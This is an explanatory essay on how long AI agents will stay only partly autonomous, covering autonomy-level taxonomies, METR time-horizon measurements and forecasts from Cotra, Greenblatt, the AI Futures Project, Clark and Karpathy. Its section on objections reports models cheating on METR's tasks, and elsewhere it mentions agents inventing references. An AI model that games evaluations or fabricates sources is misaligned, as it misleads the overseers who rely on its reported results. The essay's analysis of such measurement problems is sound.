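# How long AI agents will remain only partly autonomous

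## What partial and full autonomy mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act. It can run code, browse the web, edit files or send messages, and it works through a task in many steps instead of returning a single answer. Companies and researchers now give agents tasks that would take a skilled person hours. But a person still sets the task, approves the risky steps, checks the result, and takes over when the agent gets stuck. This arrangement is called partial autonomy. Under full task autonomy, an agent would carry a task from assignment to finished result, and nobody would need to stand by to step in.

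Forecasts of how long partial autonomy will last range from a few years to indefinitely. Much of the spread comes from disagreement about the technology, but some comes from people using "agent" and "autonomous" to mean different things.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the literature and finds no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI includes independence in its definition, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes them as systems in which a large language model directs its own process and use of tools. An OECD working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, sorts the features that recur in such definitions. The 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, is stricter than OpenAI's definition and reserves the label "AI as an agent" for its top level, fully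 autonomous AI. Under that usage, a system that stops to ask permission is not yet an agent, so no agent can be only partly autonomous.

Agency and autonomy are better kept separate. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. It defines autonomy as how far the agent's developers have designed it to work without its user.

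### Five levels, one research request

Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy, each named for the user's remaining role. To show how the levels differ, they keep the model, the computer and the user's request the same throughout. They use a frontier model that can operate a computer through its screen, browse, run code and write documents, on an ordinary computer it shares with the user. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

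At level 1 the user is an *operator*. She breaks the request into pieces herself and decides to look for reports before working with any data. The agent suggests search queries when she opens a browser, summarises a report when she presses a key, and offers code completions when she starts plotting a dataset. It takes no action that she hasn't requested or accepted.

At level 2, the user is a *collaborator* who shares the planning with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user rewrites it directly. The agent reads and summarises reports, while the user handles the hypotheses and the data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent notifies the user, who decides to skip it. If she sees the agent looping on a search or inventing references, she can take over and finish the work herself.

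At level 3, the user becomes a *consultant*. The agent plans and executes the work, and the user steers it through messages and comments. For example, if she wants to see the research questions before any quantitative analysis begins, the agent drops the analysis from its plan. It also asks her which parts of the literature to read more closely and checks its references with her. She can pause the agent and have it redo earlier steps, but she may no longer be able to do them herself.

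At level 4, the user is an *approver*, and the agent contacts her only when it hits a problem it can't resolve or needs her sign-off. Before the run, she lists what requires her approval, such as any login screen. The agent shows her its plan for information only. It picks the datasets itself, asks her for a key when an analysis tool requires one, and works around the tool if she doesn't have one. At the end, it checks with her that a casual, bullet-pointed report will do.

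The *observer* at level 5 gets a finished report with code and figures. Beyond that, she can only read the activity log or use an emergency off-switch.

The same model could operate at any of these levels, which is why Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision. A strong agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent can have a lot if its task is simple enough. Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which does sums in the background all day without supervision.

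This scale's top level is strict, which matters when using the scale to date the end of partial autonomy. A level 5 agent does not need the user's involvement and provides no way for the user to be involved. An agent that never needs help, but whose user can still interrupt and redirect it, is fully autonomous for most purposes and has no obvious place on the scale. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI system, so the scale measures human involvement only when a human issued the request. A research agent that checks with a supervising agent at every turn would count as level 3 even if no person had looked at the work all week.

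### What the driving levels add

The best-known ladder of this kind is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard for cars that the association of vehicle engineers first issued in 2014. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted it for AI agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), replacing the driver with a "principal", the person or group for whom the agent acts.

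| Level | SAE International, for driving | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human does all the driving | *No autonomy*: the system acts only as the principal dictates |
| 1 | *Driver assistance*: one automated function helps the driver | *Restricted*: one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest |
| 2 | *Partial*: several functions work together; the driver must stay engaged | *Partial*: a range of automated tasks; the principal must stay engaged |
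| 3 | *Conditional*: the system does all the driving in some conditions; the driver must be ready to take over | *Intermediate*: most tasks; the principal gives input on critical decisions |
| 4 | *High*: the system does all the driving in specific conditions and needs no driver there | *High*: all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal keeps oversight for the rest |
| 5 | *Full*: the system drives in all conditions | *Full*: all tasks, with no oversight |

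Two of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of autonomy are called partial and full. Under partial autonomy the principal "must remain engaged and be ready to take control at any time", while under full autonomy the system is "able to perform all tasks without oversight or control".

SAE's levels describe a feature's design, so a driver's conduct doesn't change them. Someone who stops watching the road with Level 1 cruise control engaged is still the driver, even while neglecting that role. The level applies to the feature in use at that moment, since one car can have several features at different levels. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the technically equivalent text that SAE publishes jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destination from the driving task. Someone therefore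 still decides where a Level 5 car goes, just as someone else still chooses the task for an agent with full task autonomy.

The most important distinction in SAE's levels of driving automation is between Levels 3 and 4, and it depends on who handles *fallback*, the response when the system fails or meets conditions it wasn't designed for. A Level 3 traffic-jam feature does all the driving on a congested freeway but needs the human to take over when the traffic clears. A Level 4 feature confined to one city centre handles fallback itself. For instance, after a complete power failure, it brings the car to what the standard calls a minimal risk condition.

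Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 4 system does everything in certain circumstances, but the principal keeps oversight in case those circumstances lapse or the system misbehaves. On a plain reading, this leaves a person in the fallback role, whereas SAE's level 4 assigns that role to the machine.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also apply their levels differently from Feng and colleagues. They rate particular systems: ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at level 3, and a Waymo robotaxi at level 4. Sonnet's rating is based on its ability to execute long sequences of actions without direct supervision. Feng and colleagues couldn't assign Sonnet a level without knowing how its developer had set it up. Lassiter and Bent classify the scales accordingly, with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's based on the agent's task performance and Feng's on the user's role. SAE's original scale is based on designed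 roles, so in this respect it is closer to Feng's than to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's adaptation of it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do grant that a system's profile can shift a good deal with its tools and deployment, so the two approaches differ less than the ratings suggest.

### Ability, permission and the backstop

An agent given the research request might be able to write a sound report alone nine times in ten. The user's employer might still bar it from logging in to paid databases. Whatever the employer allows, somebody may have to check the reports to catch the faulty one. What the agent can do, what it is allowed to do, and whether a person must catch its failures can each change independently.

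*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at ExxonMobil, describes a review procedure that rates what an agent can do separately from what it is allowed to do. The capability rating runs from a model that recognises patterns on request to a system that could run a whole operation. Reviewers then choose an allowed level no higher than the capability rating supports, after weighing how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and who would answer for it. The allowed levels are informally named "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". At "eyes on", agents carry out multi-step work, but a person must approve the actions or there must be a way to undo or mitigate them. At "mind on", people set the goals and limits beforehand and don't approve individual steps. Zheng and colleagues expect most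 real applications to stay at "eyes on" or below. They describe a data engineering agent inside the company that they deliberately hold to a lower level despite its high capability rating.

Such decisions depend heavily on whether an action can be reversed. A command that has already run in a chemical plant can't be undone, unlike an agent's change to a code repository. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts Feng's levels for regulated settings, adds that human approval doesn't make an action any more reversible. Context matters too. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, gives the example of a robot that is fit to work alone in a warehouse but isn't permitted to do so in a care home, although its abilities are the same in both places.

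"Standing behind" an agent can mean answering for what it does or stepping in when it fails. Zheng and colleagues leave accountability with the organisation even at "mind off", much as an employer answers for staff who work unsupervised. Under full task autonomy, the organisation can still answer for the agent, but nobody has to keep some attention free to notice a failure and finish the job.

Partial autonomy can therefore persist for different reasons. An agent may need an approver because it gets one report in ten wrong, or because a regulation requires approval. Better models would remove the need for an approver in the first case but not the second.

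Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to measure how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a threshold $T$, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a standby user begins to approve or reject its actions, then to offer advice, then to share the work, until the agent reaches $T$. Its level is determined by the least involvement it needs to reach $T$. This is slightly at odds with the claim that autonomy is independent of capability, because the level depends on $T$. The same agent might need no help to succeed half the time but constant consultation to succeed 98% of the time.

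### A task, an occupation or a sector

The date when partial autonomy ends also depends on whether we mean a task, an occupation or a sector. Partial autonomy has already ended for narrow enough tasks, as the calculator agent shows. An occupation combines many tasks with background knowledge and frequent conversation with people, so agents could finish most of its tasks unaided and still be unable to do the whole job. A sector combines occupations, and one missing part can stop the whole sector.

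Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines three thresholds for a sector by imagining that either the people or the machines disappear from it. $Y$ is the sector's output with both at work, $Y_M$ is its output with only the machines, and $Y_H$ is its output with only the people.

- *Adequacy*: $Y_M > 0$. The machines can produce something by themselves, however badly.
- *Parity*: $Y_M > Y_H$. Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people.
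- *Supremacy*: $Y_M > Y$. Removing the people raises output.

Farming hasn't reached the first stage. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% without tractors and harvesters, but they would fall by 100% without people, because the machines can't run on their own. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. Chess is at the far end of the scale. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use only computers. A human with a computer partner can still draw against a computer, but only by deferring to the partner on every move, so the human adds nothing.

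When a sector reaches parity, people may still be better than the machines at many important subtasks, so a firm would have good reason to keep them. Partial autonomy could therefore continue well past parity. Only supremacy gives a firm reason to remove people altogether for the sake of output alone. Adequacy may be reached without anyone noticing. Cotra thinks AI research is already close to adequacy, but nobody would test this by handing a laboratory over to machines that could barely keep it going.

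Her earlier definition of "full automation" of AI research sets a threshold somewhere past parity. It is met if the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and see progress slow by less than 25% ($Y_M > 0.75\,Y$ in the notation above). She admits that the 25% is arbitrary. She says that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing only the definition can "easily double or triple your median forecast".

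People who use the same definition can still disagree about whether a system meets it. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, was among those who disagreed.

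### Time horizons and the success bar

For single tasks the usual yardstick is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each one takes them. Agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task as a function of the human time $t$. A standard form of such a curve is

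$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. With $\beta = 1$, chosen for easy arithmetic, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. Both figures come from one curve with two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. METR (2026), a note on the method's limits by one of the paper's main authors, warns that improvement on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon by changing the fitted curve.

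A four-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

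A time horizon measures capability at a specified success rate. Tasks shorter than the horizon can't necessarily all be delegated, since METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The people METR timed were also new to each task, like a new hire, so the tasks are a poor match for what an experienced employee does in the same number of hours. None of the tasks involves back-and-forth with a person, and a time horizon alone doesn't distinguish partial from full autonomy. METR acknowledges in its note that if an agent reached a three-year horizon, the figure alone wouldn't show whether it could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with no feedback at all.

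Opinions on how long partial autonomy will last fall into roughly three groups. Some people, including Cotra, expect it to end within a few years, at least in AI research, as agents improve and begin to speed up their own development. Others expect it to last a decade or more. One reason, which Cotra and Narayanan debate in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, is that agents must learn from failures in real use, and those failures accumulate slowly. Still others think people should stay involved even once agents could manage alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel lean this way, calling full autonomy undesirable except under tight containment.

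## The view that partial autonomy will last only a few years

Most people who expect partial autonomy to end within a few years start from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take people. The horizons have doubled every few months, and several more years of doubling would take them from a day or two of work to a year-long project. Critics mostly accept that the horizons have grown but doubt that this growth can show when partial autonomy will end.

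### METR's series

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
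| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | listed by METR in May 2026 | at least 16 hours | not given |

The first four rows come from METR (2026), the January revision of the series, known as Time Horizon 1.1. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times that METR's hired professionals took in their successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable human attempts, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. The agent then tries each task six times. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated before METR fits the success curve and reads the horizon from it.

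The trend is a second fit on top of the first. METR takes the models that were at the frontier when they came out and fits their horizons to

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

where $h_0$ is the horizon at the start of the period, $t$ is the time since then, and $D$ is the doubling time. For models released up to March 2025, this exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would shoot off to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve for now. It has seen no slowdown, and the early part of such a curve says very little about where it will level off.

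The horizon's doubling time depends on the period measured. It is about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. In April 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, gave estimates between these extremes. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated 4 months and Eli Lifland 4.5 months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In a year, the horizon would grow about 3.6-fold with a doubling time of 196 days, 8-fold with 4 months, and 17-fold with 89 days.

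The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. In January METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. GPT-5's rose from about 2 hours 18 minutes to the 3 hours 34 minutes in the table. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same.

Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. Counting from May 2026, the seventh would come around January 2028 at the 89-day rate, in September 2028 at the four-month rate, and in early 2030 at the 196-day rate. So people who agree that the trend will continue can still disagree by two years about when it reaches a given point. These dates are for succeeding half the time on software tasks, but unattended work usually needs a much higher success rate.

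Some people who hold this view expect horizons to double faster as they get longer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that an agent able to notice its mistakes and recover from them can keep going, so in principle nothing limits the length of task it can finish. As agents approach that point, each doubling should be easier than the one before. If he is right, an exponential fitted to past data will underestimate future progress, and agents could go quite suddenly from needing occasional rescue to needing none.

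METR's newest measurements only partly support this optimism. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated the evaluations relevant to AI research. The update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR also asked the models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful.

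### The forecasts and their endpoints

In Planned Obsolescence in 2026, Cotra forecast when AI would reach the three thresholds she had defined for AI research. She didn't think agents had reached the first, adequacy, and expected them to get stuck within weeks if they had to run AI research without people. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within one more. The last step would be short because, at parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers where they now have thousands. Greenblatt gives her median for parity as early 2030, a little over three years from December 2026. Adding a year for supremacy gives about 2031.

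Cotra's recent forecasting errors have been underestimates of AI progress. In January 2026, her median guess was that the longest measured horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought this much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long.

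Greenblatt expects parity slightly later than Cotra does. He gives it a 30% chance by the end of 2028, and his median is early 2031, a bit over four years from December 2026. He defines parity as the point where the leading AI company would do better to fire everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research than to go back to the AI of 2020. He defines full automation as the point where firing those people would slow progress by only about 5%, and he gives it perhaps a 26% chance by the end of 2028. He raised that estimate from about 15%, partly because agents had completed very large software projects whose results were easy to check.

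Greenblatt warns against estimating how long partial autonomy would last after parity by subtracting one median from another. Suppose that two steps in a row each take one year with probability 60% and ten years with probability 40%. The median for each step is one year, but both steps go quickly only 36% of the time, so the median for finishing both is eleven years. Subtracting the medians gives ten years for the second step, when its true median is one. The same thing happens with Greenblatt's own forecasts. His median for AI that beats top human experts at practically all cognitive work is around mid-2034, about 3.5 years after his median for parity. Yet if parity arrives before 2035, he expects the gap between the two to be about 1.75 years.

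The AI Futures Project uses a different milestone, the *automated coder*. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo reported that his median moved in April from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the change came from METR's revised series and newly tested models. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. By August, the medians in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The uncertainty is much larger than the differences between these medians, with Lifland's 10th percentile at June 2027 and his 90th at October 2070.

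By then the group had stopped relying on time horizons alone, since nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. They now prefer *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that the doubling time is five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

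$$5 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which, from August 2026, means May 2028. Today's uplift is a shaky input, though. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound is 1.04, the bottom of a METR study's range of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is biased downward. Anthropic's employees, asked in April, gave answers that averaged 4. With the lower value, the formula gives spring 2030. With the higher one, it gives September 2027.

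In November the group's forecasts moved again, by more than before. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that most of the acceleration came from AI. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive during 2027. Roughly, this means a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

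The biggest single influence on these new forecasts was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of it because, as the report discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Another reason for caution is that the forecasters' own model, even on Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November, and they haven't worked out why it was wrong. They did try several simpler extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat the fastest scenario as the baseline.

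Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made one of the boldest forecasts. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he gave about a 30% chance by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement. His median date is therefore no later than about the end of 2028.

| Forecaster, 2026 | Endpoint | Forecast | Time from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
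| Cotra | parity in AI research | median early 2030 | a little over 3 years |
| Greenblatt | parity in AI research | 30% by end of 2028; median early 2031 | 2 years; a little over 4 years |
| Kokotajlo (August) | automated coder | median November 2027 | 11 months |
| Halstead (August) | automated coder | median January 2029 | about 2 years |
| Lifland (August) | automated coder | median January 2030 | about 3 years |
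| AI Futures Project (November) | superhuman AI researcher | probably during 2027 | 13 months or less |
| AI Futures Project (November) | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | 13 months |
| Clark (May) | AI builds its successor without people | 30% by 2027; 60% by end of 2028 | about 2 years for the 60% |

Several of these endpoints, like parity, could be reached while agents are still only partly autonomous. An automated coder is in effect Cotra's parity applied to software engineering, and a superhuman researcher is also defined by a choice between all-AI and all-human teams. Clark's endpoint, Cotra's supremacy and the automation of all white-collar work are much closer to full task autonomy, and forecasts for them range from about one year to Greenblatt's seven or eight.

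Many of the dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The AI Futures forecasts are for progress without a substantial deliberate slowdown, and Greenblatt's mostly leave out aggressive policy responses. That assumption may not hold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. If it happened, partial autonomy could last longer than forecast even if the forecasters were right about the technology.

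### Objections to the trend and the dates

METR has few tasks at about the lengths that matter most for the forecasts. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR timed people on just five of those. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and in its February progress report METR (2026) described the whole set as nearly saturated. When an agent completes almost every task, its score depends on a handful of tasks and some technical choices. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for those models were somewhat too high. The interval for Opus 4.6 is a bigger problem, because its upper end is more than twelve times its lower end. That gap equals over a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

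Supporters of this view reply that the growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people's times differ from one another. With a four-month doubling time, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about five months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR happened to use more skilled people on its harder tasks, a possible bias that has not been tested.

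Cheating is a bigger problem for these measurements than the human times are. METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress. Believers in short timelines can point out that even 11.3 hours is long by the standards of 2025, but it is slightly below the estimate for Opus 4.6, so on that count Sol wasn't an advance. The low figure seems more relevant to partial autonomy, because if an agent gets past the checks without doing the job properly, someone still has to look at its work.

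METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted data on 26 AI models. He found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of around 5 or 6 minutes, so the 89-day doubling time since 2024 partly reflects this easy stretch. Above 30 minutes, though, Fithian's curve is close to what METR assumes, and progress didn't stall there. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon went from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling about every 113 days. This suggests that four months is a better estimate of the doubling time than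 89 days, and it gives little support to an estimate of 196 days.

Even some people with short timelines expect progress to slow. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an essay prompted by the January revision, estimates that time horizons have recently grown tenfold a year. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, accounts for a sizable share of computing spending. It still gives a median estimate of three years until AGI.

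Another objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that both METR's chart and the AI 2027 scenario badly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can do, and that the gap is widening. His best evidence is OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often agents complete the company's researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

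Naam is clearly right that the 50% horizon for real work at OpenAI is far below 16 hours. If we fit a METR-style curve to those two groups of tasks, it comes out at roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. But on the same rough calculation, it doubled about every five months, which isn't much slower than METR's trend. At that rate, it would reach 16 hours about fourteen months after October, a delay that hardly refutes the view that partial autonomy will last only a few years. Naam's point about higher success rates is stronger. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's chart or AI 2027 would suggest. That slow growth matters more for partial autonomy than fast growth at 50%, because people leave agents unattended only when they can rely on them.

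The last objection concerns the forecasters' own record. AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58–66%, which they preferred to the 75% they got by averaging the individual predictions.

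A lag of this size doesn't support the longer timelines. January 2027 is 21 months after the scenario came out. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so coding automation would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo did expect some further delay, because spending on computing and the supply of researchers can't keep growing so fast. But after later data came in, their estimate of the pace rose to about 75% in July, and in August the group put it at 70–90%. At 75%, coding automation would arrive in August 2027 and superintelligence at the end of 2028.

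By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI progress was ahead of the scenario on one measure. They worked out from METR's report that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate, a level that AI 2027 had predicted for five months later. The earlier grades averaged many kinds of prediction, so this single measure doesn't show that progress is now ahead of the whole scenario, and it rests on one company's internal figures. But the speed-up of AI research by AI is the part of the scenario that matters most for what happens next, and the forecasters had been too cautious about it.

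## The view that partial autonomy will last a decade or more

People who expect partial autonomy to last a decade or more mostly accept that agents are improving quickly. But they think that once an agent can do a task well, making it dependable enough to leave alone takes years, and companies take even longer to reorganize their work around it. They therefore argue less from trend lines than from how long earlier technologies took to go from a working version to everyday use.

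### Karpathy's decade of agents

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave the best-known version of this view in October 2025. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the decade of agents, rather than the year of agents that people in the industry were talking about. By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern a company would hire. That standard is close to full task autonomy, although real interns get a good deal of supervision.

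Karpathy said the agents of the time weren't intelligent enough for this. They couldn't use a computer properly or handle enough kinds of input, and they forgot what users had taught them. He thought researchers could solve all of these problems in about ten years. His estimate was a hunch based on some 15 years of watching predictions in the field succeed or fail. Fortune (2025) covered the interview, and Karpathy described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions.

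Karpathy's evidence about coding came from his own work. He had just spent more than a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a simple ChatGPT clone from start to finish, and agents had been little help. The training ran on eight graphics processors, which have to combine their results at every step. Programmers usually use a standard component for this, but he had written his own routine. The models couldn't adapt to it and kept suggesting the standard component. They also added unnecessary safeguards and called outdated functions. They did better on boilerplate. They also helped him rewrite one part in Rust, a language he barely knew, because he already had a version he understood and tests to catch mistakes.

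He concluded that agents were weakest at writing code that nobody had written before. New AI systems need that kind of code, and he agreed with Patel that this was one reason his timelines were longer than those of AI 2027.

Karpathy also thought the main training method was crude. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem hundreds of times, and training then strengthens every step of the successful attempts, including the wrong turns. A person would go back over the work and decide which parts had gone well. He knew of nothing in current models that did this.

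Even if these defects were fixed, an agent would still face what he calls the gap between a demo and a product. Around 2014, he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car and thought the technology was nearly finished. He describes what followed as a "march of nines", in which reliability rises from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%, and so on. He says each added nine takes the same amount of work, although it removes fewer failures than the last. During his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines. He thinks production software, unlike hobby projects, needs this reliability as much as self-driving cars do, since one security hole can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people.

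If software moved at Tesla's pace, going from 90% to 99.99% would take 5 to 7.5 years, and one more nine would bring the total to about 7 to 10. Karpathy didn't derive his estimate of a decade this way, but it is consistent with this range. However, equal work needn't take equal time. If agents take over some of the engineering, or companies put far more people and computing into it, later nines could come faster than earlier ones. Patel argued that self-driving teams had to build perception and common sense from scratch, while language models already have a good deal of both, and that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy readily agreed that software spreads much faster than anything physical, but he doubted that models generalise well enough to gain perception and common sense without further work.

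### What Karpathy has said since

Part of this argument was out of date within about two months. In November 2025, Karpathy did about 80% of his coding by hand and left 20% to agents. By December the proportions had reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post quoted by Simon Willison (2026). The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that he asked an agent in plain English for a video analysis dashboard. The agent solved the problems it ran into by itself and finished in 30 minutes. He said the same work would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

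Karpathy didn't think people could stop checking agents' work. In January he advised anyone whose code mattered to watch agents "like a hawk", The Decoder reported. He said the simple slips had gone, but agents would still make a wrong assumption and build on it without asking, or write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In a talk later that year at the venture capital firm Sequoia, summarised in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said he could no longer remember when he had last corrected an agent. Yet he also described an agent that had linked customers' payment accounts to their login accounts by matching email addresses, which failed when a customer used two different addresses. A demo would never reveal a bug like that, and reaching the later nines of reliability means finding such bugs.

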